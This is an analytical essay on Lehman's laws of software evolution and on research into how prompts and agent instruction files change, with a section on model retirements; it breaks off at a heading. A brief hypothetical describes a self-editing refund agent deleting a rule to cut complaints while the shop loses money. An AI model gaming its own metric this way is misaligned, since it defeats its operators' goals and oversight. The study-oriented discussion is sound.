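*Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) lists all eight laws. Lehman did not define a fixed measurement for each, so the last column of this table gives reasonable candidates.

| Law | In plain words | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | A program in use must keep adapting or it becomes less satisfactory | Modules changed per release, and users' satisfaction when changes stop |
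| 2. Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more tangled unless somebody works to prevent it | Dependencies between modules, share of modules handled per release, and hours spent tidying |
| 3. Self-regulation | Growth varies around a steady trend, because pressure to add features and pressure to pause balance out | Modules added per release, and whether small releases follow big ones |
| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | A team gets through about the same amount of useful work throughout a system's life | Modules changed per day |
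| 5. Conservation of familiarity | People can absorb only so much novelty, which limits growth per release | Modules added per release, and faults or delays after unusually large releases |
| 6. Continuing growth | Users keep needing functions that the program lacks | Number of functions offered to users |
| 7. Declining quality | A program seems to get worse unless its maintainers keep up with its surroundings | Reported faults and complaints over time |
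| 8. Feedback system | Users, managers and developers steer development through many interacting loops | Whether a simulation with these loops predicts releases better than one without them |

In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman separates continuing change from continuing growth by their causes. Continuing growth comes from features that the builders left out for lack of time or money. If the refund agent can't offer store credit, for example, staff issue it by hand until they get tired of doing so and ask for the feature.

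Programs need continuing change because the assumptions built into them stop being true. The world is unlimited and builders have limited time, so they have to make assumptions, some without noticing. Using the program then changes the setting that its requirements came from. The refund agent's author may have assumed that customers ask for refunds only when something is wrong with the goods. Once the agent pays within a minute, some customers will order shoes in three sizes and return two. The unedited prompt then rests on an assumption that the agent's quick refunds helped make false.

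Increasing complexity has a different cause. Developers usually make each change to meet an immediate need, on top of all the earlier changes, so the parts of the system come to depend on each other in ways nobody planned. Ten refund rules make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 rules make 190. Most pairs will never conflict, but a maintainer has to know which ones might.

Merging and simplifying the rules, which Lehman calls anti-regressive work, leaves the maintainer less time for new features. If the maintainer skips this work, each new feature takes longer to add. Lehman concludes that growth slows either way if resources are limited.

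### The inverse-square model

Lehman's collaborator Władysław Turski turned this slowdown into an equation:

next size = current size + *E* / (current size)²

Here size is the number of modules, and *E* is a constant that stands for the work a team puts into each release. Lehman and colleagues tested the equation on 21 releases of FW, a financial transaction system that the company Logica had installed at about a hundred sites.

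For FW, the best value of *E* is about 220 million. At 1,000 modules, the next release should add 220,000,000 / 1,000², or 220 modules. At 2,000 modules it should add only 55, a quarter as many. By this formula, a system would take about ten releases to grow from 1,000 modules to 2,000, and more than 80 to double again.

Starting from FW's actual first size and applying the equation over and over gives these figures:

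| Release | Actual modules | Modules from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 977 | 977 |
| 2 | 1,344 | 1,207 |
| 6 | 1,595 | 1,667 |
| 11 | 1,902 | 2,005 |
| 16 | 2,151 | 2,253 |
| 19 | 2,315 | 2,378 |
| 21 | 2,699 | 2,455 |

An equation with one adjustable number fits this well, at least until the jump at release 20, but a straight line fits about as well. The straight line's average error is 86 modules, against about 75 for the equation, and Lehman and colleagues concede that the two fits do not differ significantly. They prefer the equation partly because it needs less data. Its error settles after six releases, while the straight line's takes longer.

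Their other arguments are less persuasive. They reject the straight line because no system can grow forever, but sizes from the equation also rise without limit, though ever more slowly. They also take the constant *E* as support for the conservation of organisational stability. Calculated separately for each release, *E* ranges from zero at release 10, when FW didn't grow, to about two billion at release 20. The work rate is therefore constant only as an average over many releases.

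Lehman and colleagues counted the fit as support for increasing complexity too, although they had no measurements of FW's complexity. Growth could also slow because customers run out of things to ask for. They put a question mark against the laws of self-regulation, conservation of familiarity and declining quality.

### Linux

Linux was a good place to look for a slowdown because its kernel, the core of the operating system, was already large, and hundreds of people contributed to it with much less central planning than a company would impose. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 kernel versions released between 1994 and January 2000 and found that growth sped up, though they had expected it to slow down.

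They fitted a curve to the development releases, the ones in which programmers try out new features. If *d* is the number of days since version 1.0, the number of lines of code, without comments and blank lines, is close to:

0.21*d*² + 252*d* + 90,055

The curve gives about 552,000 lines after 1,000 days and 1,434,000 after 2,000, so Linux gained about 462,000 lines in the first thousand days and 882,000 in the second, nearly twice as many. Under the inverse-square model, each release should have added less than the one before.

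Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected to measuring its size in lines of code. He had counted modules, and thought the number of lines depended too much on a programmer's taste and habits. This objection is weak, because Godfrey and Tu found that the number of source files grew at about the same rate as the number of lines. Herraiz and colleagues also cite studies of thousands of systems in which different measures of size gave comparable results.

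A more serious difference is that Lehman measured time in releases, while Godfrey and Tu measured it in days. They used days because Linux had stable and experimental versions in parallel, and putting these in one sequence would have created false dips. A project that releases more and more often can add less in each release and still grow faster every month. The Linux curve therefore doesn't strictly refute the equation, but it does refute the practical expectation that a system must grow more slowly as it gets bigger.

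Linux also lacked the conditions that Lehman gave for a slowdown. He assumed limited resources, but as Linux became popular, companies such as IBM contributed large amounts of code. He also assumed that changes would get tangled up with each other, but more than 60% of the Linux code consisted of drivers, which each let the system use a particular kind of device and are mostly independent of each other. A programmer can add support for a new network card without knowing much about sound cards. So although Linux is a strong counterexample to a universal slowdown, it is only weak evidence against Lehman's explanation of why slowdowns happen.

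*The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, by Israeli and Feitelson, examined 810 versions from 14 years. According to Herraiz and colleagues' summary of the results, growth stopped accelerating and became linear from version 2.5 on, at about the time the project stopped running stable and experimental branches in parallel. Up close, even the earlier acceleration looked like a series of straight segments that curved upwards only when taken together.

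Israeli and Feitelson also tracked complexity with a standard measure that counts the independent paths through each function (a named piece of code that does one job). The average fell over time, mainly because developers kept adding small functions, so the fall doesn't necessarily contradict the law of increasing complexity. Suppose a program has ten functions with ten paths each, and a developer adds ten more with two paths each. The average drops from 10 to 6, but the total rises from 100 to 120, and the original ten functions are no easier to work on.

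### The laws one by one

Herraiz and colleagues tabulate nine studies that tested the laws on open-source software, including the two Linux studies above. The counts below for each law include partial results. Not every study tested every law, and one study partly upheld and partly rejected conservation of familiarity, so it counts both for and against that law.

| Law | Studies upholding it | Studies rejecting it |
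|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | 9 | 0 |
| Increasing complexity | 1 | 8 |
| Self-regulation | 3 | 5 |
| Conservation of organisational stability | 2 | 7 |
| Conservation of familiarity | 3 | 5 |
| Continuing growth | 9 | 0 |
| Declining quality | 1 | 3 |
| Feedback system | 1 | 1 |

There is less independent evidence than the counts suggest. At least four of the nine studies used Linux, and one pair of researchers wrote two of them. The only study that upheld the laws of increasing complexity and declining quality was a qualitative review of eight projects, without measurements.

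The laws of continuing change and continuing growth have the strongest support, and Herraiz and colleagues conclude that both still seem valid. However, most of the studies measured size and growth, so they show that successful projects keep changing but not that a project would become less satisfactory if it stopped. A better test would compare users' opinions of similar programs, some of which nobody had changed for years.

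The law of continuing change also risks becoming true by definition. The largest study covered 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge, many of them small or abandoned. Herraiz and colleagues argue that projects that have stopped evolving cannot count as E-type. If so, no E-type program could break the law. We can still assume that the refund agent must keep changing, because the provider is about to withdraw its model. For agents in general, the law has good support as a description of what happens to software people use, but less support as a claim about what would happen if they left it alone.

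The law of increasing complexity has the weakest support. Herraiz and colleagues take the results to mean that later changes did not become harder to make. Most of the studies based this on growth, on the reasoning that a project could not speed up if its code were getting harder to change, but that inference is weak when the number of contributors is also rising. Many researchers still take the law as a starting point. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (Sridharan, Mäntylä and Rantala, 2025) presents it as background, and finds that more than 21% of over 9,000 open-source projects contain comments in which developers admit that some code is outdated. This shows that old code accumulates, but a project can keep obsolete code without becoming more complex.

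The evidence for the laws of **self-regulation, organisational stability and familiarity** is mixed. Rapidly accelerating growth is evidence against both a constant work rate and a limit on how much people can absorb, so researchers often rejected several laws at once because of one finding about growth. However, Israeli and Feitelson found that Linux stayed familiar through minor releases and lost that familiarity at major ones, which suggests that the familiarity law holds for some periods of a project's life but not between them.

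Whether the law of **declining quality** holds depends on how one measures quality. Linux improved on an index of how maintainable its code is. Another review that Herraiz and colleagues describe found that the number of reported defects in open-source projects tended to grow, which possibly supports the law. But a more popular program has more people looking for defects, so the number can rise without the program getting worse.

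**Feedback system** has hardly had a real test. Israeli and Feitelson assumed it was true from the way the Linux community works.

The results also depend on who writes the software. In a 1988 thesis that Herraiz and colleagues summarise, Pirzada compared three branches of the Unix operating system. The commercial branch slowed down as Lehman expected, while the research branch grew rapidly and the academic one accelerated. Pirzada attributed the slowdown to commercial pressure, which constrains growth and lets the structure deteriorate. In the SourceForge study most projects grew steadily or slowed down, but around 40% accelerated, usually large projects with many contributors. A company's refund agent is more like commercial Unix than like Linux, because it has paid staff, deadlines, a limited budget and no volunteers. Its maintainer can therefore take only modest reassurance from the finding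 that the law of increasing complexity fails in open-source projects. Separate evidence addresses whether prompts grow like code.

### Whether they are laws

The laws are hard to refute partly because of their wording. The law of increasing complexity holds that complexity rises "unless work is done" to reduce it, so a defender can attribute slowing growth to rising complexity and growth that doesn't slow to the team's work on reducing it. Only a record of the time spent on that work could distinguish these cases. The feedback system law is even harder to refute, since almost any organisation whose users can complain has feedback.

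Lehman also never specified which measurements should count. When he dismissed the Linux result because Godfrey and Tu had used different ones, he was relying on a condition he hadn't written into the laws. Herraiz and colleagues add that he reworded the laws to keep up with changes in how people develop software, not in response to contrary findings. He and a collaborator explicitly rejected amendments such as Pirzada's proposal to restrict one law to commercial software.

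A reader commenting on Colyer's article is harsher, calling Lehman's data "so small it would be ignored today" and arguing that he stated and reworded so many laws that some were bound to seem true. This criticism is fair for the laws as a whole, but less so for the law of continuing change, which has kept essentially the same meaning since 1974 and has held up on much larger samples.

Critics objected to the word "law" from the start. Some argued that the patterns come from human choices, which people could change through better education, for example. Lehman replied in 1996 that the laws describe many people and organisations acting together, and that software engineers have to accept them as constraints from outside their discipline. This use of the word is reasonable, since supply and demand also consists of human choices and no single shopkeeper can change it. But the reply works only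 if organisations can't easily escape the pattern, and academic Unix and Linux seem to have escaped parts of it.

Some thought Lehman's laws described only IBM in the 1970s. He answered that data from several other systems supported his conclusions, or at least didn't contradict them. He admitted that he had called them laws partly on the basis of strong intuition.

Lawrence, who had tested the laws in 1982 and confirmed only continuing change and increasing complexity, objected that Lehman's analysis was not statistically significant. Lehman called this a misunderstanding. He had never claimed to derive the laws from statistical models, since "even in the best case there were only some twenty data points". He saw them as an emerging theory that drew on experience of software development as well as data. This defence clears him of a statistical mistake, but in making it he conceded that the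 release data could not establish the laws, and "law" is too strong a word for most of the eight.

A pattern can still help with planning if it holds for only one team. Colyer describes Lehman's analysis, in the 1980 paper, of the releases of an operating system he called System X. Releases in which staff changed unusually many modules per day tended to be extremely troublesome and to need a lot of cleaning up afterwards. System X's managers could work out a safe pace from their own records.

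## Whether prompts and agent instructions follow Lehman's laws

Lehman based his laws on the release records of conventional programs. Prompts and instruction files leave similar records when developers keep them under version control, and several research groups have studied these records since 2024. Lehman claimed the laws only for E-type programs, which carry out a human activity and have to change along with it, so his claim covers agents only if they are E-type.

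### Whether an agent is an E-type program

According to *Promptware Engineering* (2025), developers change prompts in response to changes in the surrounding code, language model updates and user feedback. The shop's refund agent is an easy case because all three affect its prompt.

A fixed text classifier is harder to place, because its type depends on its task. Suppose the shop also has a prompt that only labels each incoming email as English or French. It takes no actions, so it isn't an agent, and it runs on an open model whose weights the shop has stored. Languages change very slowly and the stored model doesn't change at all, so the prompt could work unedited for ten years. It is closest to a P-type program, like one that plays chess, because the problem stays the same. If the labels were "urgent" and "not urgent", the prompt would be E-type, even on the same model. What counts as urgent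 depends on what the shop sells and how many staff it has, and customers may start writing "urgent" once they notice that it gets a faster reply.

A coding agent's instruction file both gives orders and describes a project. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is phrased as a command but records how the code looked when someone wrote the line. Such a line can become wrong when the code changes, even if nobody edits the file. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its instruction files still listed version 18 for 13 days. An instruction file is therefore E-type if it describes an E-type project, as most projects are.

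An agent that edits its own instructions raises a different problem, because Lehman assumed that people make the changes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, call it "endogenous evolution" when a system can rewrite the files that direct its behaviour, such as stored procedures and memories. Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, distinguish this from ordinary adaptation, in which an agent changes what it does but keeps the goals its designers gave it. They built a prototype that starts with a text description of a simulated environment and a few basic functions. When it meets something it cannot interpret or use, it generates new goals and code, tests them, and keeps what works. The prototype found workable goals without help, but had trouble preserving successful behaviour and became less robust as the environment grew more complex.

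The law of continuing change holds that a program must change, whoever changes it, so a self-editing agent can still be E-type. But the agent may misjudge what counts as an improvement. If the refund agent could edit its prompt to reduce complaints, it might delete the Friday line, and complaints would fall even if the shop was losing money. Its next maintainer would also inherit lines that no person wrote. Coding projects already have such lines. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 106,279 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched agent instruction files and found that 24.5% carried a coding agent's signature.

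### Additions and removals

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the large studies and the closest to the refund agent, because it looked at prompts inside applications. From a collection of prompts in Python projects, the researchers kept projects with at least 50 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), ten contributors and six months of active development. They compared successive versions of each prompt up to August 2024 and found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories. They labelled each change by hand, sometimes with more than one label, for a total of 1,463 labels. Additions made up 30.1% of these, changes of meaning 25.5%, rephrasings 17.4% and removals 8.8%, so developers added something about 3.4 times as often as they removed something. In a trial, the two labellers' labels overlapped by only 65%, but the gap between additions and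 removals is too wide for that to explain.

Most edits to a prompt's content concerned detailed instructions and constraints, like a line forbidding Friday refunds. Developers changed the statement of the main task only twice.

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 instruction files for three coding tools, from 1,925 repositories. They read each file's full commit history and found that developers usually add a little and delete less. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and median deletions were under 15 words for all three tools. They also labelled 100 commits made after a file was created. Sixty-six added instructions, and only 19 of the 139 labels were for deletions.

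Shanto and colleagues collected 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories, but had change records for only 448 of them. They counted the section headings that each change added or removed, and sorted these into 16 topics. Additions outnumbered removals in every topic, and by about 3.9 to 1 overall (4,297 to 1,099). For build and installation instructions, the count was 959 to 239. Some of the excess may come from changes that created a file, since every heading in a new file counts as an addition.

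The three ratios are similar although the researchers counted different things, which makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one method of counting.

### How often the files change

The two studies of instruction files seem to disagree about how often developers revise them, largely because they present similar figures differently. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59% to 67% of the files, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit, and concluded that developers actively maintain them. Shanto and colleagues stress that 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change, which means that 59.6% had more than one.

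The close match is partly luck, though. In a full commit history, a single commit means nobody has edited the file since its creation. The records that Shanto and colleagues used leave out changes developers made by hand, so we can't infer from their 40.4% how many files never change.

Other counts vary much more, probably because they cover different kinds of project.

| Files | Share never edited after creation |
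|---|---|
| Instruction files in active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars (Zarzycki) | 18% |
| Instruction files in projects that coding agents contribute to (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues) | 33% to 41% |
| AGENTS.md files in an earlier study that Zarzycki cites | 50% |
| AI configuration files in 441 company repositories, from a study that Xu and Wu cite | 74% |

The company figure is the most relevant to the shop and the least encouraging. It doesn't show whether those files still suited their projects or whether everyone had forgotten them.

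The law of continuing change predicts that a file nobody edits will become less satisfactory, so an unedited file is consistent with the law. Xu and Wu tested something close to this prediction by building 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, as if the team had changed its practice and forgotten to update the file. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

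The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly did what the file said. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI changed working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project no longer passed its original tests. According to Xu and Wu, the agents followed the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. When Xu and Wu added one sentence telling the agents to follow the code if the two disagreed, the agents did so in 91.4% of their choices, and every run passed its tests.

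This is good evidence that an outdated instruction does harm, but it doesn't show how often instructions become outdated, because Xu and Wu created the conflicts deliberately. They cite a separate check of 356 public repositories, which found that 23.0% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. Their remedy needs up-to-date code, but the shop has no code that states the correct refund policy, so the agent would see nothing that conflicts with an outdated Friday line.

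### What happens to individual instructions

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026), the most detailed newer study, follows single instructions instead of whole files, tracing 247,694 of them through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled from its first version, with a peak increase of 226%. That average depends heavily on a few files that grew enormously. The median file with more than one version gained only about 19%, and 26.6% of repositories with more than one version ended with fewer instructions than they started with.

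Maintainers seldom pruned instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared (67.2%) did so in mass rewrites, where a single commit removed at least three-quarters of the file's instructions. Outside these rewrites, old instructions were safer than new ones. If *a* is the number of commits since someone added an instruction, its chance of deletion at that commit is roughly:

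0.072 × e^(−0.222*a*)

This gives a chance of deletion of 5.8% after one commit and 0.8% after ten. The chance halves about every three commits, which is too fast for the risks to add up to certain deletion. Multiplying the chances of survival over all later commits gives about 74.5%, so on this curve roughly three in four instructions stay until someone rewrites the whole file.

Chakrabarti argues that maintainers keep old instructions because they no longer know the reasons for them. Older instructions are less likely to disappear than newer ones. They should be more likely to disappear under the rival explanation, which he attributes to Lehman, that instructions become outdated as requirements change. An instruction's author also deletes it 1.33 times as often as other people do, which fits the idea that knowing the reason makes deletion easier.

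The argument is persuasive about why people delete so little, but it doesn't show that old instructions are still correct, because an outdated instruction can survive if nobody notices that it is outdated. Another possibility is that people delete poor instructions early, so the ones that remain are better. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fitted the data worse, although usefulness is hard to measure from commit histories.

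He also ran an experiment in which the requirements never changed. He took writing tasks whose instructions a program can check, such as using no commas, and hid the instructions from a language model, which had to reconstruct them by adding and deleting lines in a prompt. After each failure, the model received only a vague complaint, for example that the word count was off. After 51 rounds, the prompts had 211.3% more instructions than the originals. When the model recorded its reason for each line and could read those reasons later, the excess was only 1.4%, and the prompts met the same share of the hidden requirements (44.0%).

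The original prompts had only two or three instructions, but the result shows that a prompt can grow even when nobody wants anything new from it, which Lehman's account of growth doesn't cover. The result also matters for agents that edit themselves, because the maintainer here was a language model. In a shorter version with three models from one family, the most capable model left the largest excess, 571.9% compared with 67.7% for the least capable. Handing maintenance to a better model may therefore make the growth worse unless the model records its reasons.

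### Verdicts on the eight laws

| Law | Verdict | Evidence from prompts and instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | Supported | Most public files change after creation, and outdated ones mislead agents |
| Increasing complexity | Untested | Researchers have counted words and instructions, but not how instructions affect each other |
| Self-regulation | Untested | Some files grow, shrink in a rewrite and grow again, but the cause is unclear |
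| Conservation of organisational stability | Untested | No study has measured the work done per month |
| Conservation of familiarity | Untested | No study has checked whether unusually large edits cause trouble for maintainers |
| Continuing growth | Supported | Additions outnumber removals by three or four to one |
| Declining quality | Weakly supported | An experiment with outdated files, and a short-lived rise in compliance after updates |
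| Feedback system | Untested | Edits often follow failures, but this shows at most one feedback loop |

No study contradicts any of the laws, but that says little when five of them have had no real test.

Lehman distinguished continuing change from continuing growth by their causes, and *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on causes. It identifies the reasons for 511 changes to rules in projects that used AI code editors. Developers extended the rules to new parts of the project or new editor features in 29.4% of the changes, and added missing background in 26.2%. Another 18.8% kept the rules in line with code that had changed, which is the clearest case of adaptive maintenance. Only 9 changes (1.8%) removed obsolete or redundant rules.

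Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 developers, and 77.8% said they changed rules to correct the AI's mistakes, but corrections made up only 6.3% of the changes in the records. The researchers suggest that frustrating errors are more memorable. The records may also understate corrections, if developers fix errors without mentioning them in the commit. Developers made 69% of the recorded corrections by adding a rule.

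Even here, not every kind of rule grows. Developers seldom changed rules about security and performance, but when they did, they deleted them more often than they added or modified them. Cai and colleagues think these rules were too vague to help, as "write secure code" would be.

Lehman took slowing growth as a sign of increasing complexity, but the growth of instruction files doesn't slow as the inverse-square model predicts. Chakrabarti's estimates imply that when a file is twice as long, maintainers add about 10% more instructions per commit but also delete about two-thirds more. If both patterns continued, deletions would eventually catch up with additions, so his claim that prompts "grow without bound" is stronger than his data support.

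The mass rewrites look like **self-regulation** because they resemble the pauses for repair that Belady and Lehman saw in OS/360. Measured in number of instructions, the median file grew more slowly after a rewrite, gaining about 21% of its full size in the ten commits before and regaining only about 12% in the ten commits after. Chakrabarti reports faster growth after a rewrite, at 4.8% per commit against 2.8% before, but the higher percentage is of a much smaller file. The comparison covers 52 files, and only 5.0% of the messages on rewrite commits mention that the file had grown too long or needed trimming.

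Besides Xu and Wu's experiment, the evidence for **declining quality** comes from Cai and colleagues, who checked how well projects complied with 160 rules before and after developers changed the rules. Average compliance rose from 49.1% before the change to 72.1% after it. It peaked at 76.0% in the commit that changed the rule and had fallen to about 65% four or five commits later. This could be the start of a decline, but five commits is a very short period, and developers may have updated the code to match the rule in the same commit, which would make the peak unusually high.

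On the **feedback system** law, Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2% of updates to GitHub Copilot instructions came within two weeks of a coding agent's pull request failing or needing heavy review. Developers may well have been responding to the failure, but something goes wrong in most two-week periods of a busy project, so the timing could be coincidence. Chakrabarti's experiment comes closer to testing the law, since a simulated loop of failures and edits produced both growth and occasional mass rewrites. However, it left out users and managers, who are central to the law.

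### Length and complexity

In the data from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, the median Claude Code instruction file has 485 words, and the median commit adds 57 words and removes 15. If every commit adds a net 42 words, the file will have roughly 485 + (20 × 42), or 1,325 words, after 20 commits. This is plausible, since Zarzycki found a median of 818 words in popular projects, and a tenth of those projects had more than 3,010.

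The projection depends on several assumptions:

- The typical commit adds and removes the median amounts. The median net change could be quite different, because the commits that add the most may also remove the most.
- Growth stays constant, and nobody rewrites the file.
- The file starts at 485 words, although that figure comes from files that had often grown already.
- The file gets 20 commits. The files in the study averaged about six for Claude Code, four for OpenAI Codex and three for GitHub Copilot, so 20 means an unusually busy file or a much older one.

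Complexity can grow faster than length, because any two instructions could conflict. Thirty instructions form 435 pairs, while ninety form 4,005, about nine times as many. Real files seem to grow mostly by gaining instructions. In Chakrabarti's data, the number of instructions had more than tripled by the end of a file's history, while the average instruction had become only about 5% longer.

The number of pairs is only an upper limit. A list of 90 commands for building different parts of a project may be no harder to maintain than a list of 30, just as Linux could add drivers without complicating its other code. A prompt can also become more complex without growing much. If someone adds "except for members" to the line "no refunds on orders placed on a Friday", that line now depends on every other line that deals with membership. In Zarzycki's study, 53.7% of the instruction sets had at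 least one such exception.

Prompt edits sometimes introduce conflicts, but researchers have found few. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to check 1,262 prompt changes for new inconsistencies. It flagged 205, and the researchers confirmed 15, or 1.2% of all the changes. This is probably an underestimate, because they checked only the flagged changes. Eight of the 15 were contradictory instructions, such as a prompt that asked for chapters that were "not short" and later said "Keep it short!" Four were structural faults like misplaced tags, and three were mismatches between an instruction and the output format. Even a low rate can matter for a prompt that people edit often. If each edit carried an independent 1.2% risk, a prompt would have about a 21% chance of acquiring at least one inconsistency in 20 edits.

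Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same repository. They found that 62 pairs (16.1%) diverged, meaning that an agent would act differently depending on which file it read. None of the pairs were outright contradictions. Half of all the pairs covered different parts of the project, so some of the differences were probably intentional. This is a problem of coordination between files, and it can arise even if each file is short and consistent.

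Chakrabarti cites research showing that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions rises, which could happen even if none of them conflict. He also examined 11 cases where maintainers had rewritten a long file, reducing the average from 111 instructions to 27. Agents using the shorter files met fewer of the requirements in test tasks, 37.5% compared with 42.1%. Because removing three-quarters of the instructions lowered the result by less than five percentage points, many of the deleted lines probably did little in these tasks, but some mattered. A maintainer who wants to shorten the refund prompt likewise can't easily tell whether the Friday line matters.

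None of these studies properly tested the law of increasing complexity. A proper test would have to measure how often changing one instruction alters the effect of another, and whether this becomes more common as a prompt ages.

### Coding agents and business agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public coding projects, where developers can see quickly whether an instruction works because the code fails its tests or a reviewer complains. The shop may never learn of a wrongly refused refund if the customer gives up. It might therefore edit its prompt less often than a coding project does, and leave mistakes in it for longer. If a company adds a rule after every complaint, though, its prompt could grow faster. Chakrabarti states that his results do not cover system prompts. Tafreshipour and colleagues studied prompts more like the shop's, but their data end in August 2024 and come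 from open-source projects.

The studies' samples also overlap. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues drew their repositories from a collection of projects that use coding agents. Shanto and colleagues used the same collection, and Chakrabarti took his repositories from the list that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had compiled. Agreement among these three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. Zarzycki's census is more independent, because its projects were selected by popularity and recent activity.

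A study that has not yet reported results could help to separate adaptive changes from other kinds. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, June 2026) is a plan to classify more than 10,000 commits to instruction files by the standard categories of maintenance. The study will also examine when each kind of change occurs and whether the quality of agent-written code differs afterwards. It uses the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected, so it can better explain the changes in that sample but can't show whether companies' own agents change in the same way.

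## When the model changes beneath an unchanged prompt

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody edits its prompt, because providers replace the models that interpret it. *Promptware Engineering* compares the model to a runtime environment, the software that carries out a program's instructions. An ordinary runtime normally gives the same output for the same input and reports an error when something goes wrong, but a language model usually produces some answer even then. With a new model, the refund agent might apply the Friday line more strictly or ignore it, and no error would appear in the logs.

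Moving ordinary code to a new compiler poses a milder version of this problem, because the text stays the same while the thing that interprets it changes. But most programming languages have a published definition, so if the program breaks, the programmer can usually work out whether the program or the compiler is at fault. An agent's maintainers have no such definition of what an instruction like "be understanding about late returns" should make a model do.

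### Silent updates, withdrawals and upgrades

In a silent update, the model changes while the agent's settings stay the same. For example, Google offers model names that always point to its latest stable version, so an agent that uses one moves to a new version without a code change. In an announced withdrawal, the provider sets a date after which requests to the old model fail. An upgrade that the maintainer chooses is the easiest to manage, because the maintainer can test the new model first and go back to the old one if the results are bad.

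If nobody reads the announcement that a model is being retired, an agent can move to a new model without staff knowing. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on its Azure cloud service on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Microsoft emails retirement notices to the subscription's owner, who may be the employee who left. A maintainer can turn off automatic upgrades, but then the agent stops working on the retirement date. For an agent that pays out money, stopping is probably better than changing models automatically, because staff will quickly notice that it has stopped.

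The surrounding code may need changes too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, among the settings the company has removed. Programs that still send it to the newest version of Anthropic's interface get an error. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that releases of a coding agent tended to perform worse when they made large changes to the code that connects it to model providers. In one release, a change to how that code translated the model's tool requests caused a fault that tests of the tools themselves could not detect.

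### Withdrawal schedules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its general models, and Anthropic promises 60 days. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model, while Google announces one after the next stable version comes out. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since September 2026. Older models fall under *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and stay available for at least 12 months.

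The lifetimes below run from a model's release, or from the date in its name, to its retirement.

| Provider | Notice | Lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months; GPT-4.1: 21; GPT-4o (August 2024 version): 29 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 16 months for the models retired or scheduled for retirement since Claude 3.5 |
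| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 18 months, or less for some other companies' models |
| Google | No fixed period in its general policy | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 12 months; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Varies by model |

These promises are not entirely reliable. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that this came "without required notice". Google, by contrast, postponed one image model's retirement by more than five months, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

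The date also depends on who hosts the model. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1's retirement for October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Once AWS has scheduled a model's removal from Bedrock, a customer who doesn't use the model for 15 days may lose access to it. An agent that runs once a quarter could therefore lose its model well before the official date.

Providers withdraw other services too. OpenAI plans to shut down its stored prompts, its Evals tool for running test suites, and its Agent Builder on 30 November 2026. A maintainer whose predecessor relied on these has to move the prompt and the tests as well as the model.

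### Forced migrations in five years

If each model lasts *L* months and is already *a* months old when the agent adopts it, the number of forced migrations in five years is:

60 / (*L* − *a*), rounded down

| Model lifetime | Adopted on release day | Adopted three months after release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 6 |
| 16 months | 3 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3 | 4 |
| 24 months | 2 | 2 |

If models last about as long as recent ones have, the refund agent would face about three to six forced migrations in five years. An agent that relies on models from two providers could face twice as many. Moving to a model late in its life can mean having to migrate again soon. When Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 in April 2026, the replacement it recommended, Haiku 4.5, had less than six months of guaranteed life left. Haiku 4.5 outlasted its guarantee and was still running in December, but maintainers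 couldn't have counted on that in April.

Older kinds of software last longer. Microsoft supported Windows 10 for ten years, from July 2015 to October 2025. PostgreSQL's developers support each major version of the database for five years, and GCC's developers maintain each release series of the compiler for about three. More importantly, a copy that a company runs itself keeps working after support ends. An unsupported database still answers queries, though at a growing security risk, and an old compiler still compiles, whereas requests to a retired model return an error. Companies that rent a hosted database are closer to the position of an agent's maintainer, because the host may require an upgrade.

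### How much behaviour shifts

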